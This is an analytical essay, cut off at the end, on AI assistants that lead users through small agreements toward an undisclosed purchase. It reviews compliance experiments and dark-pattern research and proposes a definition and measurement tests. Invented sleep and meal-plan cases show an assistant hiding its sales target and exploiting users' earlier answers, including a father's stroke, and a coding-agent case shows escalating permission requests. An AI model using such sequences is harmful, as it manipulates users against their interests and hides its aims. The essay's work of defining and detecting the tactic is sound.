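# AI assistants that steer users through incremental commitments: how to define, measure and prohibit the tactic

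## How small agreements lead to larger ones

An incremental-commitment tactic is a sequence of requests in which agreeing to earlier ones makes a person more likely to accept a later one than if it had come first. The small first request is the opening request, and the larger, later one is the target request. Salespeople, fundraisers and recruiters have long used such sequences, and AI assistants can use them too. Social psychologists have run experiments on them since the 1960s.

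In an invented example of the pattern, a woman asks the assistant on a sleep company's website why she wakes at four every morning. The assistant gives sensible advice and offers to turn it into a free seven-day plan, and she says yes. It asks how much she wants to fix the problem, out of ten, and she answers eight. It then asks what medication she takes so that it can adjust the plan, and she tells it. On the third day it suggests a sleep tracker, free for a month with a card on file, and she agrees. On the tenth day it reminds her that she said eight out of ten and has kept to the plan so far. It then offers to set up the annual programme for $240, and she pays.

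She would probably have closed the window if the assistant had asked for $240 in the first minute. Nothing the assistant wrote was false, and each step looks like ordinary help, which also proceeds by small questions and agreements. A tax assistant, for example, has to ask about income before it can say anything useful about deductions. A definition has to distinguish the tactic from ordinary help, and the psychology is relevant because it concerns how much the earlier agreements contributed to the last one.

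To measure how much a staged sequence of requests contributes to agreement, a researcher needs an upfront comparison, which is a similar group of people who get the target request straight away, with all its terms. The sequence effect is the acceptance rate after the staged sequence minus the rate in the upfront comparison. The earliest well-known experiments used this design.

### The founding experiments

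Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments in 1966 under the title *Compliance Without Pressure*. In the first, a caller from a supposed consumer group telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked each to let five or six men into her house for two hours, free to go through her cupboards, to list the household products she owned. Among women who heard only this request, 22.2% agreed, compared with 52.8% of those who had answered a few questions about household soaps three days earlier.

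Two further groups helped to show what caused the increase. Some women had agreed to answer the questions, but the caller hung up without asking them; 33.3% of these women accepted the target request. Others had only heard a description of the organisation, and 27.8% accepted. With 36 women in each group, neither figure differs reliably from 22.2%. Familiarity with the caller therefore explains little of the increase, and agreeing to a small request may have less effect than carrying it out.

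In the second experiment, the target request was to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" in the front yard. Of the residents who heard only that request, 16.7% agreed. The others had received one of four opening requests about two weeks earlier: to display a small sign or to sign a petition, on either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Among residents first asked to display a small sign about safe driving, which matched the target in both topic and task, 76.0% agreed to the large sign. In each of the other three groups, between 47% and 48% agreed, even when the opening request was the petition about keeping California beautiful, which matched the target in neither. A different person made the second request, so these residents were not simply agreeing to help the same person again.

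The foot-in-the-door technique involves asking for something small first so that a larger request is more likely to succeed. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1978) studied a related technique, the low-ball, in which the requester wins agreement on good terms and then reveals a drawback. They telephoned psychology students to recruit them for an experiment that started at 7 a.m. When the caller mentioned the time at the outset, 31% agreed to take part, compared with 56% when the caller got their agreement first and mentioned the time afterwards. The low-balled students were also more likely to turn up (53% against 24%).

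Their second experiment compared the two techniques in a student dormitory, where the favour was to display charity posters. Students who learned only after agreeing that they had to fetch the posters from downstairs put them up more often than students who knew this from the start or students who had first granted a smaller favour. In the third experiment, the low-ball worked only when students had made the initial decision freely. A much larger study, discussed below, has since made the role of free choice harder to understand.

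### What changes between the first request and the last

Several techniques are so similar that people use their names loosely. The clearest way to tell them apart is by what has changed by the time of the final request.

| Technique | First step | Last step | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foot-in-the-door | A small request, which the person grants | A larger, separate request | The size of the request, upwards |
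| Low-ball | The target request on good terms | The same request on worse terms | The cost of a deal already agreed |
| Bait-and-switch | An attractive product | A different product, usually dearer | The product |
| Door-in-the-face | A large request, which the person refuses | A smaller request | The size of the request, downwards |
| Sunk-cost escalation | An investment of money, time or effort | A further investment in the same thing | The amount the person stands to lose by stopping |

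The standard example of the low-ball is a car sale. In Burger and Caputo's (2015) version, customer and salesperson agree on a price, and the salesperson then claims to discover that the dealer would lose money and that the car costs $500 more. In a bait-and-switch, by contrast, the first offer disappears. According to the *low ball* entry on the persuasion website Changing Minds, the bait is also often outside the sale, such as in an advertisement, while a low-ball happens within a single transaction.

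In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then retreats to the smaller request they wanted all along. It involves no earlier agreement, so it falls outside the incremental-commitment tactic, although a rule against pressure selling might well cover it. Sunk-cost escalation can happen without a persuader. People keep putting money into a failing project because of what they have already spent, and an assistant exploits this tendency when it reminds a user that cancelling now would "waste" three weeks of progress.

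Isenberg and Brauer (2022) group foot-in-the-door and low-ball together as techniques that use a small preparatory act to make people more likely to accept a more demanding request later. They include the "four walls" technique, in which the persuader asks a series of questions whose natural answers leave little room to decline what follows. They also describe strategies that remind people of their values or past behaviour. The sleep assistant's "out of ten" question fits the four walls technique, and quoting the answer back a week later is a reminder strategy. Real sequences mix techniques in this way. If the assistant had added a $30 set-up fee after the woman agreed to $240, it would have used a low-ball as well.

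### Why a first yes might matter

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for why small agreements lead to larger ones. They overlap, but they differ on when the effect should appear, and so on which safeguards would weaken it.

According to self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s, people often learn what they think by watching what they do. Someone who has put up a safe-driving sign concludes that she is the sort of person who supports such causes, which makes her more likely to agree to the next request. If so, the effect should persist when someone else makes that request, because her new belief is about herself. It should fade if she had another obvious reason for the first act, such as payment. The yard-sign experiment fits the first prediction well. But a petition about scenery also raised agreement to a sign about driving, which the theory can explain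 only if residents concluded something as broad as "I am someone who helps out".

A simpler explanation is that people want to be consistent. They dislike contradicting themselves, whether privately or in front of others, so they act in line with what they have said and done, even if their self-image hasn't changed. The woman in the example may think the programme overpriced and still feel awkward about refusing after calling the problem an eight. If this explanation is right, the effect should be stronger when the earlier commitment was explicit, when somebody else knows of it, and when the requester brings it up again.

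Cognitive dissonance theory, the best-known of the four accounts, adds a motive. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes dissonance as the discomfort of holding two relevant thoughts that contradict each other. In Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith's classic 1959 experiment, participants did a boring task and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those who got $20, supposedly because a dollar was too little to justify the lie and changing their opinion was easier. Applied to a sequence of requests, the theory predicts that people will feel measurable discomfort at the thought of refusing. Later versions also predict that the effect depends on whether the person felt free to decline the first step.

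According to the social obligation explanation, a person who has agreed once feels some rapport with the requester, or some duty to them, so refusing a second request would be rude. If this is right, the effect should disappear when someone else makes the second request. The foot-in-the-door effect evidently does not always disappear, as the yard signs show. The low-ball effect may disappear. According to Changing Minds, Burger and Petty (1981) found that the same person had to make both requests. The two techniques probably depend on different mixtures of motives, and even one technique may involve several. Burger and Caputo think three separate processes probably contribute to the low-ball.

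Some rules will work only if a particular explanation is correct. A cooling-off period or a handover to a different agent should reduce a user's sense of obligation, but would do little to change a belief she has formed about herself. A ban on quoting users' earlier statements back to them addresses only the pressure to be consistent. Rules that work whichever mechanism is responsible, such as showing the full price at the start, are attractive while the explanation remains uncertain.

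### How strong the effect is

Later research has found much smaller effects, on average, than the 1966 experiments did. The most recent large synthesis, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), pooled 217 effect sizes, covering 31,242 participants, from experiments in which a good deed came before a second choice. In the foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests (helping, volunteering, giving to charity), the average effect was g = −0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.59 to −0.29. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The synthesis coded consistency as negative, so the minus sign means that people who had done the first good deed were more likely to do the second.

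Multiplying g by π/√3, about 1.81, gives an approximate log odds ratio, so an effect of 0.44 multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.2. An opening request with that effect would raise acceptance of the target request from 30% to about 49%, or from 10% to about 20%. By the same conversion, the soap survey had an effect of about 0.75 and the matched yard signs about 1.5, more than three times the modern average.

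Earlier meta-analyses, from Beaman and colleagues (1983) onwards, generally found smaller effects, with correlations between roughly 0.1 and 0.2. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a g of about 0.2, which would raise a 30% acceptance rate to 38%. Eight extra customers in every hundred would still be valuable to a seller, but a test with fifty conversations in each group would usually fail to detect the increase.

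Even the larger estimate covers only part of what a regulator or tester would care about. Ferguson and colleagues were studying moral behaviour, so they left out foot-in-the-door studies whose requests had no moral content, such as taking part in market research. Their figure is therefore an estimate for charity and helping, and there is good reason to expect a different effect in a sale. A small good deed gives people evidence that they are generous, and generosity is a reason to give blood or money. Downloading a free sleep plan gives them no comparable reason to spend $240. People also expect sellers to want something from them and may be on guard. Buyers also have to weigh the price against other uses of the money, whereas the cupboard survey and the yard sign cost their subjects no money.

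In the same meta-analysis, however, people who had begun with a good deed were somewhat more likely to behave badly when the second choice gave them the opportunity (g = 0.25). Psychologists call this moral licensing and have studied it in self-indulgent purchases as well as in cheating. An assistant that praises a user for a month of careful saving and then offers a luxury might profit from licensing without relying on the user's wish to be consistent. Ferguson and colleagues write that current theories do not readily explain their pattern of results. A multi-site replication of the founding study on licensing found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original.

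The evidence supports a real effect for prosocial requests, probably small to moderate, but is only a loose guide to commercial ones. Estimating the size of the effect in sales requires measuring it there directly.

### The trouble with dissonance

Of the four mechanisms, dissonance has had the hardest recent test. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of the theory's standard experiments in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. In the induced-compliance paradigm, people write an essay against their own opinion, and researchers then check whether the opinion has moved towards the essay. The original study, by Croyle and Cooper (1983), had ten participants per group and reported a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations (d = 2.40).

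Most of the students wrote arguments for a policy they disliked, usually higher tuition fees. Researchers instructed one group to write. They told a second group that the choice was completely up to them, and had them sign a form saying so. A third group also had a free choice, but wrote about unrelated university policies. Dissonance theory, as researchers had taught it for decades, predicts that the second group should change their attitudes most, because they can't hold anyone else responsible for what they wrote.

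The free choosers did not support the policy more than the instructed writers did. They averaged 2.60 on a nine-point scale, against 2.66 for the instructed writers (d = −0.03). The manipulation had worked, as the free choosers rated their freedom to decline at 6.50 out of 9 and the instructed group rated theirs at 4.44. Arguing against their own view did have an effect, because the free choosers supported the policy more than students who wrote on unrelated policies, who averaged 2.14 (d = 0.26).

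Critics noted that 4.44 is near the middle of the scale, so the "low choice" students may also have felt fairly free. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued that this could explain why the two groups had similar results. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data by how free each participant reported feeling, regardless of group. They found that participants who felt they had a high degree of choice shifted their attitudes towards the position in their essay. Critics also suggested that because people now routinely click through consent forms and cookie banners, an experimenter's reminder that participation is voluntary may no longer mean what it did in 1983.

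*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) is the replication team's reply to its critics. The team notes that nine earlier studies reported even higher feelings of choice in their low-choice groups and were still interpreted as support for the theory. The reanalysis was exploratory and correlational, so students with strong opinions might both feel less free and be harder to persuade. The team also reviewed 104 earlier experiments of this type and found a median of 13.5 participants per condition, while detecting a typical effect in social psychology takes about 86. None of those experiments was preregistered. The replication team has the stronger argument on whether this procedure reliably produces the choice effect, but it agrees with its critics that one failed paradigm does not refute the whole theory.

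The replication measured students' opinions and did not follow up with a second, larger request, so it doesn't challenge the acceptance rates found in foot-in-the-door studies. It does weaken the usual explanation for why those rates rise. Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict than the others, which counts against pure self-perception, since that theory involves no inner conflict. But within the free-choice group, the students who felt most uncomfortable ended up least favourable to the policy, which is the opposite of what would be expected if discomfort drove the change. Vaidis and colleagues mention self-persuasion as another possible explanation. People who spend five minutes producing reasons for something may simply find some of those reasons good.

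Self-persuasion deserves attention from anyone who tests assistants, because an assistant can set a small essay task in any conversation by saying "Tell me why this matters to you." In the replication, reminding people that they had a free choice made no difference to their attitudes, so adding "it's entirely up to you" may not remove the pressure from a sequence of requests. In a French field study on sorting household waste, Guéguen and colleagues (2010) found that combining the foot-in-the-door with an explicit "you are free to refuse" raised compliance.

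### What a conversational assistant adds

The technique can work without face-to-face contact. Guéguen (2002) emailed students a small request for help with a file format, which made them more likely to complete a long online survey for the same sender. Researchers have since begun running similar experiments in which chatbots make the requests. The older work indicates which features of an assistant are likely to matter.

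An assistant's memory may matter most, partly because of timing. Freedman and Fraser waited three days between the small request and the larger one in one experiment, and about two weeks in the other. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Compliance Backfires*, found that when the same person made the second request immediately after the first, people were less likely to agree than if they had heard only the second. An assistant that tries to move a user from a free plan to a $240 purchase in one short chat may therefore make the sale less likely. An assistant that remembers its users can wait, and can then repeat a user's exact words from ten days earlier, which a salesperson with forty customers can seldom do.

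In the yard-sign experiment, 76% of people agreed to the larger request when the opening request had matched it in topic and task, against about 47% when the match was poor. An assistant that has learned that a user worries about sleep, money or a child's reading can choose the opening request that best matches the product it is selling, whereas a door-to-door fundraiser uses one script for everyone.

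The classic experiments used one opening request and one target request, partly because each extra contact took somebody's time. An assistant can send another message with almost no effort, so it can spread a sequence over fifteen steps, each barely larger than the one before, and pause for a month whenever the user hesitates. The experiments described here do not show whether fifteen small steps work better than one. The user might grow more committed with each step, or notice the pattern and leave. The same assistant can also make every request, which is the condition under which Burger and Petty found that a low-ball works.

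A 2025 proposal in marketing calls for AI sales agents designed to make a sequence of requests. The customer's agreement to a small first request would be a planned step towards the sale.

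## Writing a definition that spares ordinary step-by-step help

A ban on planned sales sequences of this kind needs a definition that doesn't cover tutors and tax assistants. The closest existing material is the research on dark patterns, designs that deceive, pressure or obstruct users to steer them towards choices against their interests or wishes. Researchers and regulators have been cataloguing these designs since 2010, and several resemble the incremental-commitment tactic.

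### What the taxonomies supply

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" for tricks that make people buy or sign up for things they did not mean to. Some of the types he lists unfold over several steps. "Hidden costs" are charges that appear only at the end of a checkout, much as an extra $500 appears at the end of a low-ball car sale. "Forced continuity" is a free trial that turns into a paid subscription without warning.

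*The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray, Kou and colleagues, 2018) sorts 118 examples, mostly from social media, designers' blogs and news sites, into five strategies: nagging, obstruction (making a task harder than it needs to be), sneaking (hiding or delaying relevant information), interface interference (favouring some options over others on the screen) and forced action (requiring one act before allowing another). Nagging is the strategy that most obviously happens over time. The paper's examples include the Uber app, which prompted drivers who were trying to stop for the day to carry on until they reached an arbitrary earnings goal. Incremental commitment differs from nagging in that it moves on to a larger request instead of repeating the same one.

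Mathur and colleagues (2019) crawled about 11,000 shopping websites for *Dark Patterns at Scale* and found 1,818 instances of dark patterns. Their categories drew more on social psychology and included scarcity, urgency, social proof (showing people what others have chosen) and pressured selling.

*An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merged ten taxonomies, including these three, into about 65 types on three levels. The top level contains general strategies such as sneaking, the middle level contains angles of attack such as bait-and-switch, and the bottom level contains specific executions such as a disguised advertisement. One of the top-level strategies, social engineering, covers scarcity, social proof, urgency, shaming and personalisation. Cialdini's well-known list of persuasion principles includes scarcity and social proof, but also commitment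 and consistency, which has no entry in the ontology. One likely reason is that most of the source taxonomies described websites and apps, where a screenshot can show a countdown timer but not a promise made last week.

The most relevant list for AI assistants appeared in May 2026. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation in Washington, went through hundreds of published patterns and kept 37 that could apply to chatbots. They documented some of the 37 in existing products and describe others as hypothetical, so the list shows what is possible and says little about how often it happens. These are the entries closest to the incremental-commitment tactic:

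| Entry | What happens in a chatbot | What it shares with the tactic | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy Zuckering | Follow-up questions draw out more than the user meant to share | The requests build on one another | A later request that the answers help to win |
| Disguised data collection | The company collects data "to improve the service" and builds profiles with it | A purpose the user does not know about | A series of agreements |
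| Infinite scroll | Suggestions and teasers prolong the conversation | Each yes leads to another offer | A particular destination |
| Teasers | The user gets part of something free and must pay for the rest | A free step comes before a paid one | Any use of the earlier yes, since the pull comes from what the company holds back |
| Bait-and-switch | The user responds to an attractive offer and gets something worse, or a paywall | The terms change after the user engages | More than one change |
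| Pressured selling | The chatbot repeatedly urges an upgrade | It ends in a purchase | Growth, since the request stays the same |

A rule based on names like these should define them. Brignull's bait-and-switch, for instance, is broader than the retail tactic and covers any action with an unexpected and unwanted result, such as clicking a red "X" that does something other than close a window. Joshi and colleagues give the example of Replika, a companion app, which sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that turned out to require a paid account.

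*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an entry that covers a whole sequence. Its material included the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. The paper describes a "validate-inform-extend loop", in which a chatbot praises the request, answers it and then asks something that keeps the conversation going. A user who asked about potatoes, for example, was offered more ways to cook them. The loop runs across many turns but has no target request, so a chatbot can repeat it for an hour without asking for anything beyond the user's attention.

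### A sequence without a label

An invented case shows the difficulty. A recipe company puts an assistant in its app and instructs it to lead people from a free meal plan to a $119 yearly plan, which it must not mention until the last step. A man opens the app and asks for a week of cheap dinners.

- **Day 1.** The assistant offers a free seven-day meal plan, and he accepts.
- **Day 2.** It asks about his weight, his blood pressure and any family illness, so that the plan will suit him. He answers, and adds that his father had a stroke at 60.
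- **Day 5.** It offers a free 14-day trial of a tailored plan. He has to enter a card number, but the trial will simply lapse if he does nothing. He agrees.
- **Day 18.** It tells him that he has cooked eleven of the dinners, reminds him that he wanted to avoid what happened to his father, and asks whether to keep his plan going for a year at $119. He taps "yes".

An auditor who checked each message against the 37 chatbot patterns would find little to object to. The health questions might count as Privacy Zuckering, but blood pressure is relevant to a diet. The trial lapses, so it is not forced continuity. The final message gives the full price and a clear way to refuse. The auditor could flag the mention of his father, since one of the 37 patterns covers using people's past disclosures to play on their emotions. If the company cut that sentence, the pattern would no longer apply, but the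 rest of the sequence would work as before.

Joshi and colleagues recognise the general problem that patterns which are harmless or even welcome separately can "turn 'dark'" in combination. For example, a user may want an attachment that a company then uses to sell products more effectively. They do not give a procedure for judging a combination.

### Analysing a whole path

*Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"* (Gray, Mildner and Gairola, 2023) is the main attempt to supply such a procedure. They argue that research on dark patterns has concentrated on static images and isolated types, although people experience dark patterns over time. They demonstrate their method, temporal analysis of dark patterns, on Amazon's process for cancelling a Prime membership. The method has three levels, each with its own kind of diagram.

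At the intra-page level, the analyst annotates a drawing of a single page and notes which patterns occur together. At the inter-page level, the analyst links the pages in a task flow and marks how long each pattern lasts. Some patterns exist only at this level, such as "adding steps", which is a property of the whole route rather than of any single page. The system level covers the service around the pages, including what the company's staff and software do out of the customer's sight. At this level the analyst can see, for example, that joining takes much less effort than leaving.

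The analyst first identifies the patterns using a standard vocabulary, such as the 2024 ontology, then links each one to the buttons, wording or transitions that produce it. Finally, the analyst describes how the patterns interact, especially whether one may strengthen another.

These levels carry over fairly easily to conversations. A single reply replaces the page, and the series of replies replaces the task flow. The system level includes the assistant's memory, its notifications, the payment process and the instructions from the deployer, the business that offers the assistant to users. In the meal-plan case, the most important evidence is at the system level, because the instruction to sell the yearly plan appears nowhere in the conversation.

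*Deception by Design* (Purohit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method outside AI, to a McDonald's self-ordering kiosk in Germany. The researchers played a hurried customer who always takes the first prominent option, and recorded 12 screens between the start of the order and payment. The order grew from a burger to a meal, then to a larger meal with side dishes and extra items, followed by a request for a donation. The kiosk presented the meal as €3.30 on top of a €7.69 baseline. After the customer configured the meal, a full-screen advertisement for four more products appeared before the order summary. Purohit and colleagues call this "architectural commitment exploitation", which is close to the incremental-commitment tactic, here used in a physical shop.

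The audit documents the escalation well but does not show that it works, because Purohit and colleagues simulated the customer rather than observing real ones. They cite an industry white paper reporting that kiosks raise the average McDonald's order by 11–30%, but executives attribute the increase to longer browsing as well as the prompts. The researchers did not compare the staged order with one in which customers saw every item and the total at once.

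The method has a similar limit, because its last stage relies on an expert's judgement that one pattern may amplify another and doesn't measure the effect on users. Gray and colleagues also say that the reconstruction takes too much work for large sweeps, and that screenshots alone may not be enough for it. The more basic problem in the meal-plan case is that an analyst who starts by looking for known patterns will find few in that conversation, and so will have almost nothing to connect.

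### The working definition

Temporal analysis could handle the meal plan if its vocabulary included the tactic. The definition below combines the closest entries in the taxonomies with findings from the experiments on compliance. None of the taxonomies contains it in this form.

> An assistant uses an incremental-commitment tactic when (1) it gets a user to agree to an opening request, (2) it is already pursuing a target request that it has not disclosed, (3) it relies on the earlier agreement, rather than on new reasons, to get the user to accept the target request, and (4) users would be less likely to accept the target request if they saw it upfront with all its terms.

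Gray and colleagues give entries at the middle level of their ontology a standard form, in which a pattern subverts some expectation of the user's and produces a different effect instead. In that form, the entry would read: *incremental commitment subverts the user's expectation that each request serves its stated purpose, instead producing agreement to a later request that the user would have been less likely to accept at the start.*

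**The opening request** can be for almost anything the user can grant, such as an answer, a permission, a few minutes or a rating out of ten, but it counts only if the user does something in response. This leaves out some bad conduct. Hiniker and colleagues report that some companion chatbots start arguments with their users, who then run out of free messages and have to pay to continue. That is a sequence, but it needs a different prohibition because the user never agreed to the first step.

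**The target request** has to be something the assistant is pursuing, not something that happens to come up, and it has to be undisclosed when the assistant makes the opening request. Disclosure means telling the user what the later request will be and its main terms, such as the price, the contract length or who will receive the data. A line in the app's footer about "premium options" would not be enough. If the assistant names the target but withholds one of its drawbacks, as in a low-ball, the target is still partly undisclosed, which is enough to meet this element.

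**Reliance on the earlier yes** is the hardest element to observe. Sometimes the assistant makes it explicit, as when it reminds the man what he said about his father. But the yard-sign experiment showed that a requester doesn't need to mention the earlier agreement, so a definition limited to quoted promises would miss the classic foot-in-the-door technique.

A practical check is to ask whether a competent helper with nothing to sell would have taken each early step. A dietitian would ask about blood pressure, but she would have less reason to ask how much the man wanted to change, out of ten, and then write the number down. The last message should still contain a reason to buy after an editor has deleted every reference to what the user said or did before. The editor would delete "you've come this far" but keep "the yearly plan adds recipes for low-salt lunches."

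The fourth element, **lower acceptance upfront**, separates the tactic from a sequence that takes a long time to reach an offer people would have accepted anyway. It concerns a group of users, because nobody can observe what one person would have done in a conversation they did not have. An investigator of a single complaint therefore has to establish the first three elements from the record and the fourth from a comparison among similar people.

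The definition identifies the tactic and leaves open exactly when it is manipulation, on which philosophers disagree.

### The sequence effect, and what it leaves out

The sequence effect, which is the staged acceptance rate minus the upfront one, measures the fourth element. Both rates have to include everyone who started. Suppose 1,000 users begin the meal-plan sequence, 400 of them reach the yearly offer, and 140 buy. Another 1,000 users see the same offer on the first day, and 90 buy. The sequence effect is 14% minus 9%, or 5 percentage points. If a company counted only the 400 who reached the offer, it would report an acceptance rate of 35% and a difference of 26 points. Most of that difference would come from excluding the 600 less interested people who had already left.

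Even a correctly measured positive effect does not show that anything is wrong. By day 18 the man has cooked eleven dinners. He knows whether he likes the food, whether the shopping lists are accurate and whether his children will eat lentils. The people in the upfront comparison knew none of this. If the dinners are good, more people will buy after trying them, and that is a very respectable way for the company to persuade them. The assistant has also learned about him, and may be offering a plan that fits him better than any it could have offered on the first day.

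A positive sequence effect therefore mixes at least two things: what users learned along the way and the pull of having already said yes. One way to start separating them is to add a third group that gets the same dinners and makes the same small agreements, but hears about the yearly plan and its price on day 1. If this group bought as often as the uninformed group, concealing the plan would have added little to purchases.

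A measured effect of zero does not rule out the tactic either. In the experiment where the same person made a second request immediately after the first, the sequence backfired, which shows that a clumsy sequence can lose sales. Such a sequence would not meet the fourth element, so a strict reading of the definition would clear the company. To cover failed attempts, a rule-writer can replace "would be less likely to accept" with "the sequence was likely, or meant, to make users more willing to accept". The average effect can also be zero when the sequence strongly influences some users but irritates others enough that they leave.

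### Would users endorse the decision if they saw the whole path?

The third element needs its own test. When people find out how the company led them to buy the yearly plan, those who bought it because they had learned something useful should still be content with the decision, while those who bought it because refusing had become awkward are more likely to change their minds.

To run the test, an investigator shows buyers every request in order, points out when the yearly plan first appeared, and tells them that the assistant had been working towards it since the first day. The investigator then asks whether they would make the same decision again.

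Showing them only the conversation would not be enough, because people often mistake subtle steering for normal behaviour. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, gave 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with two replies from a language model, only one of which contained a dark pattern. Participants readily noticed replies that claimed false authority, served an obvious commercial agenda or intruded on their privacy. They were much less likely to object to flattery, politeness or long-windedness, which they saw as normal for chatbots. Some participants recognised a dark pattern but still preferred that reply because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

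With 34 participants, the study can show that these reactions occur but not how common they are. Participants also compared individual replies and could see a neutral version. The man with the meal plan would probably find the tactic harder to notice, because he has no neutral version to look at and his sequence took 18 days. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz in which subtle dark patterns on a website more than doubled sign-ups to a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a sequence is harmless.

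A weakness of the endorsement test is that someone who has just paid $119 has a motive to say that it was a good idea. If people want to be consistent, or have talked themselves into the purchase, the tactic would raise endorsement along with sales. Offering a full refund together with the explanation makes the answer more informative, because a buyer who keeps the plan gives up the $119. The investigator can also ask the question before the user pays.

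Some people regret any purchase, so the staged buyers should be compared with the buyers in the upfront comparison. If 80% of the upfront buyers decline a refund and 78% of the staged buyers do the same, the staged sequence has probably not led many people into a decision they would reject. If only 50% of the staged buyers decline one, there is reason to suspect that it has. No source specifies how large the gap must be, so whoever drafts a rule would have to choose a figure and justify it.

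Buyers may also like the plan but resent how the assistant led them to it, so investigators should ask about the two separately. Buyers' satisfaction with the dinners is evidence that they had good reasons to buy, but it doesn't entitle the company to hide its aims from the next customer.

### Whether the definition should require intent

Early definitions of dark patterns centred on the designer's intent. Brignull described interfaces "carefully crafted to trick users" and stressed that they were not mistakes. In 2018, Gray and colleagues defined dark patterns by how designers use their knowledge of human behaviour. The definition in Gray and colleagues' 2024 ontology covered designs that impair users' ability to make informed choices, whatever the designer intended.

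Language models strengthen the case for that change. Shi and colleagues define dark patterns in these models as manipulative or deceptive strategies, "whether intentional or emergent", that steer users towards beliefs, decisions or behaviours they might not otherwise adopt. They take no position on developers' intent because the behaviour comes from training data, model design and deployment choices that outsiders cannot easily trace. Joshi and colleagues also classify patterns from the user's side, whether or not anyone chose them.

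Some evidence suggests that models produce such patterns without being instructed to. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, Zinke-Wehlmann (2026) reviewed 28 studies. In one, Krauß and colleagues asked language models to build websites with neutral prompts, and every site contained at least one deceptive design. In another, Carroll and colleagues describe two ways manipulation can arise without a designer intending it. Training may reward it, for example by maximising engagement, or the model may imitate manipulative text in its training data.

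Suppose the recipe company in the meal-plan case never tells the assistant to hold back the yearly plan, and instead trains it to increase sales. Versions that ask about family illness early and mention money late sell more plans, so training favours them. The man has the same conversation as before. A rule that required intent would excuse this company, even though it would catch one that had written the same tactic down.

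A definition that dropped purpose altogether would be too broad, because users of a helpful assistant will sometimes buy something after a long conversation even though the assistant used no tactic. The second element avoids this by requiring that the assistant pursue the target, meaning that its behaviour tends toward the target, whether or not anyone intended it to. Three kinds of evidence can show this: the deployer's instructions, the outcome that training rewarded, and the assistant's conduct across many conversations. A tester can check the conduct by varying what users want at the start. If people who ask about cheap dinners, food allergies and leftover rice all arrive at the yearly plan, the assistant is pursuing it.

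Intent may still matter for penalties. A company that designed the sequence deserves a harsher penalty than one that failed to notice it, but both should have to stop using it.

### Trying the definition on ordinary help

A rule based on the sequence effect alone would prohibit ordinary maths tutoring, whether by a person or an AI. A pupil who would refuse a page of quadratic equations on Monday may accept it on Friday, after a week of easier problems. But she knows that quadratics are coming, and she has a new reason to accept because the week's work has taught her how to do them. The tutor therefore meets the fourth element of the definition but not the second or third. The definition would cover the tutor if it had been steering her towards a paid course without mentioning it, and on Friday wrote that it would be a shame to stop now.

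Graded exposure therapy relies on small steps even more openly. A person with a fear of spiders may begin with a photograph, move on to a spider in a closed jar and eventually hold one. Few patients would agree to hold the spider in the first session, so the sequence effect is large, and producing it is the purpose of the treatment. The therapist falls outside the definition because patient and therapist normally draw up the list of steps together at the start. Each step also gives the patient evidence that the fear subsides. An app that delivered the same exercises but hid the final step to keep patients from leaving would meet the second element. Its designers would have to defend it on the third by showing that patients continued because of what they had learned about their fear.

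A free trial falls outside the definition if the company states the price and renewal date before the customer signs up, because the customer then knows the target request and can use the trial to judge the product. The man's trial fails this condition, even though it would have lapsed without charge, because he did not know that a yearly plan existed. A trial that silently becomes a subscription also falls outside the definition, because the company never makes a target request for the customer to accept or refuse. Brignull's "forced continuity" already covers that practice, and a rule should list it separately.

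A coding agent, which writes and runs software for a user, is a harder case. It may ask to read a folder, then to run the tests, then to install a package, and finally to use the password for the company's live database. By the fourth request the user may be approving without reading. The sequence effect could well be positive, and some users would be alarmed to see everything they had allowed. Even so, the agent has not used the tactic if it discovered the need for each permission as it worked and gave a specific reason for each. The user's inattention is still a problem, and the remedy is to make the dangerous request look different from the routine ones.

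The answer changes if the agent could tell from the start that the job required the live database, and asked for the folder first because users grant that more readily. A workable rule would require agents to list the permissions they can foresee needing before they ask for the first one, and to explain any later addition. An honest agent could usually do this in one short message. Investigators could then compare the list with a log of the agent's early planning, which will often show what it expected to need.

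The last case looks the most like the meal plan. A woman tells her assistant that she wants to run three times a week and asks it to hold her to that. Ten days later she says she is tired, and the assistant reminds her of what she said. The reminder meets the third element because it relies on an earlier commitment instead of a new reason, and it may well get her to run when a fresh suggestion would not. But she set the target herself and asked for the pressure, and the assistant hides nothing about it.

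Her permission covers only running, so the assistant may not quote her promise when it offers her a $180 pair of shoes. She can also withdraw her permission. If she says on a calm Sunday that she no longer wants the reminders, the assistant should stop sending them. If she says so at six in the morning, just after her alarm goes off, her meaning is less clear, and the assistant could reasonably ask whether she wants to skip one run or end the arrangement.

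## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

The woman who asked her assistant to hold her to three runs a week invited its pressure, but the man with the meal plan did not. Under the working definition, the recipe company used an incremental-commitment tactic on him. That doesn't settle whether the company also manipulated him, and anyone writing a rule against "manipulation" has to know what the word covers.

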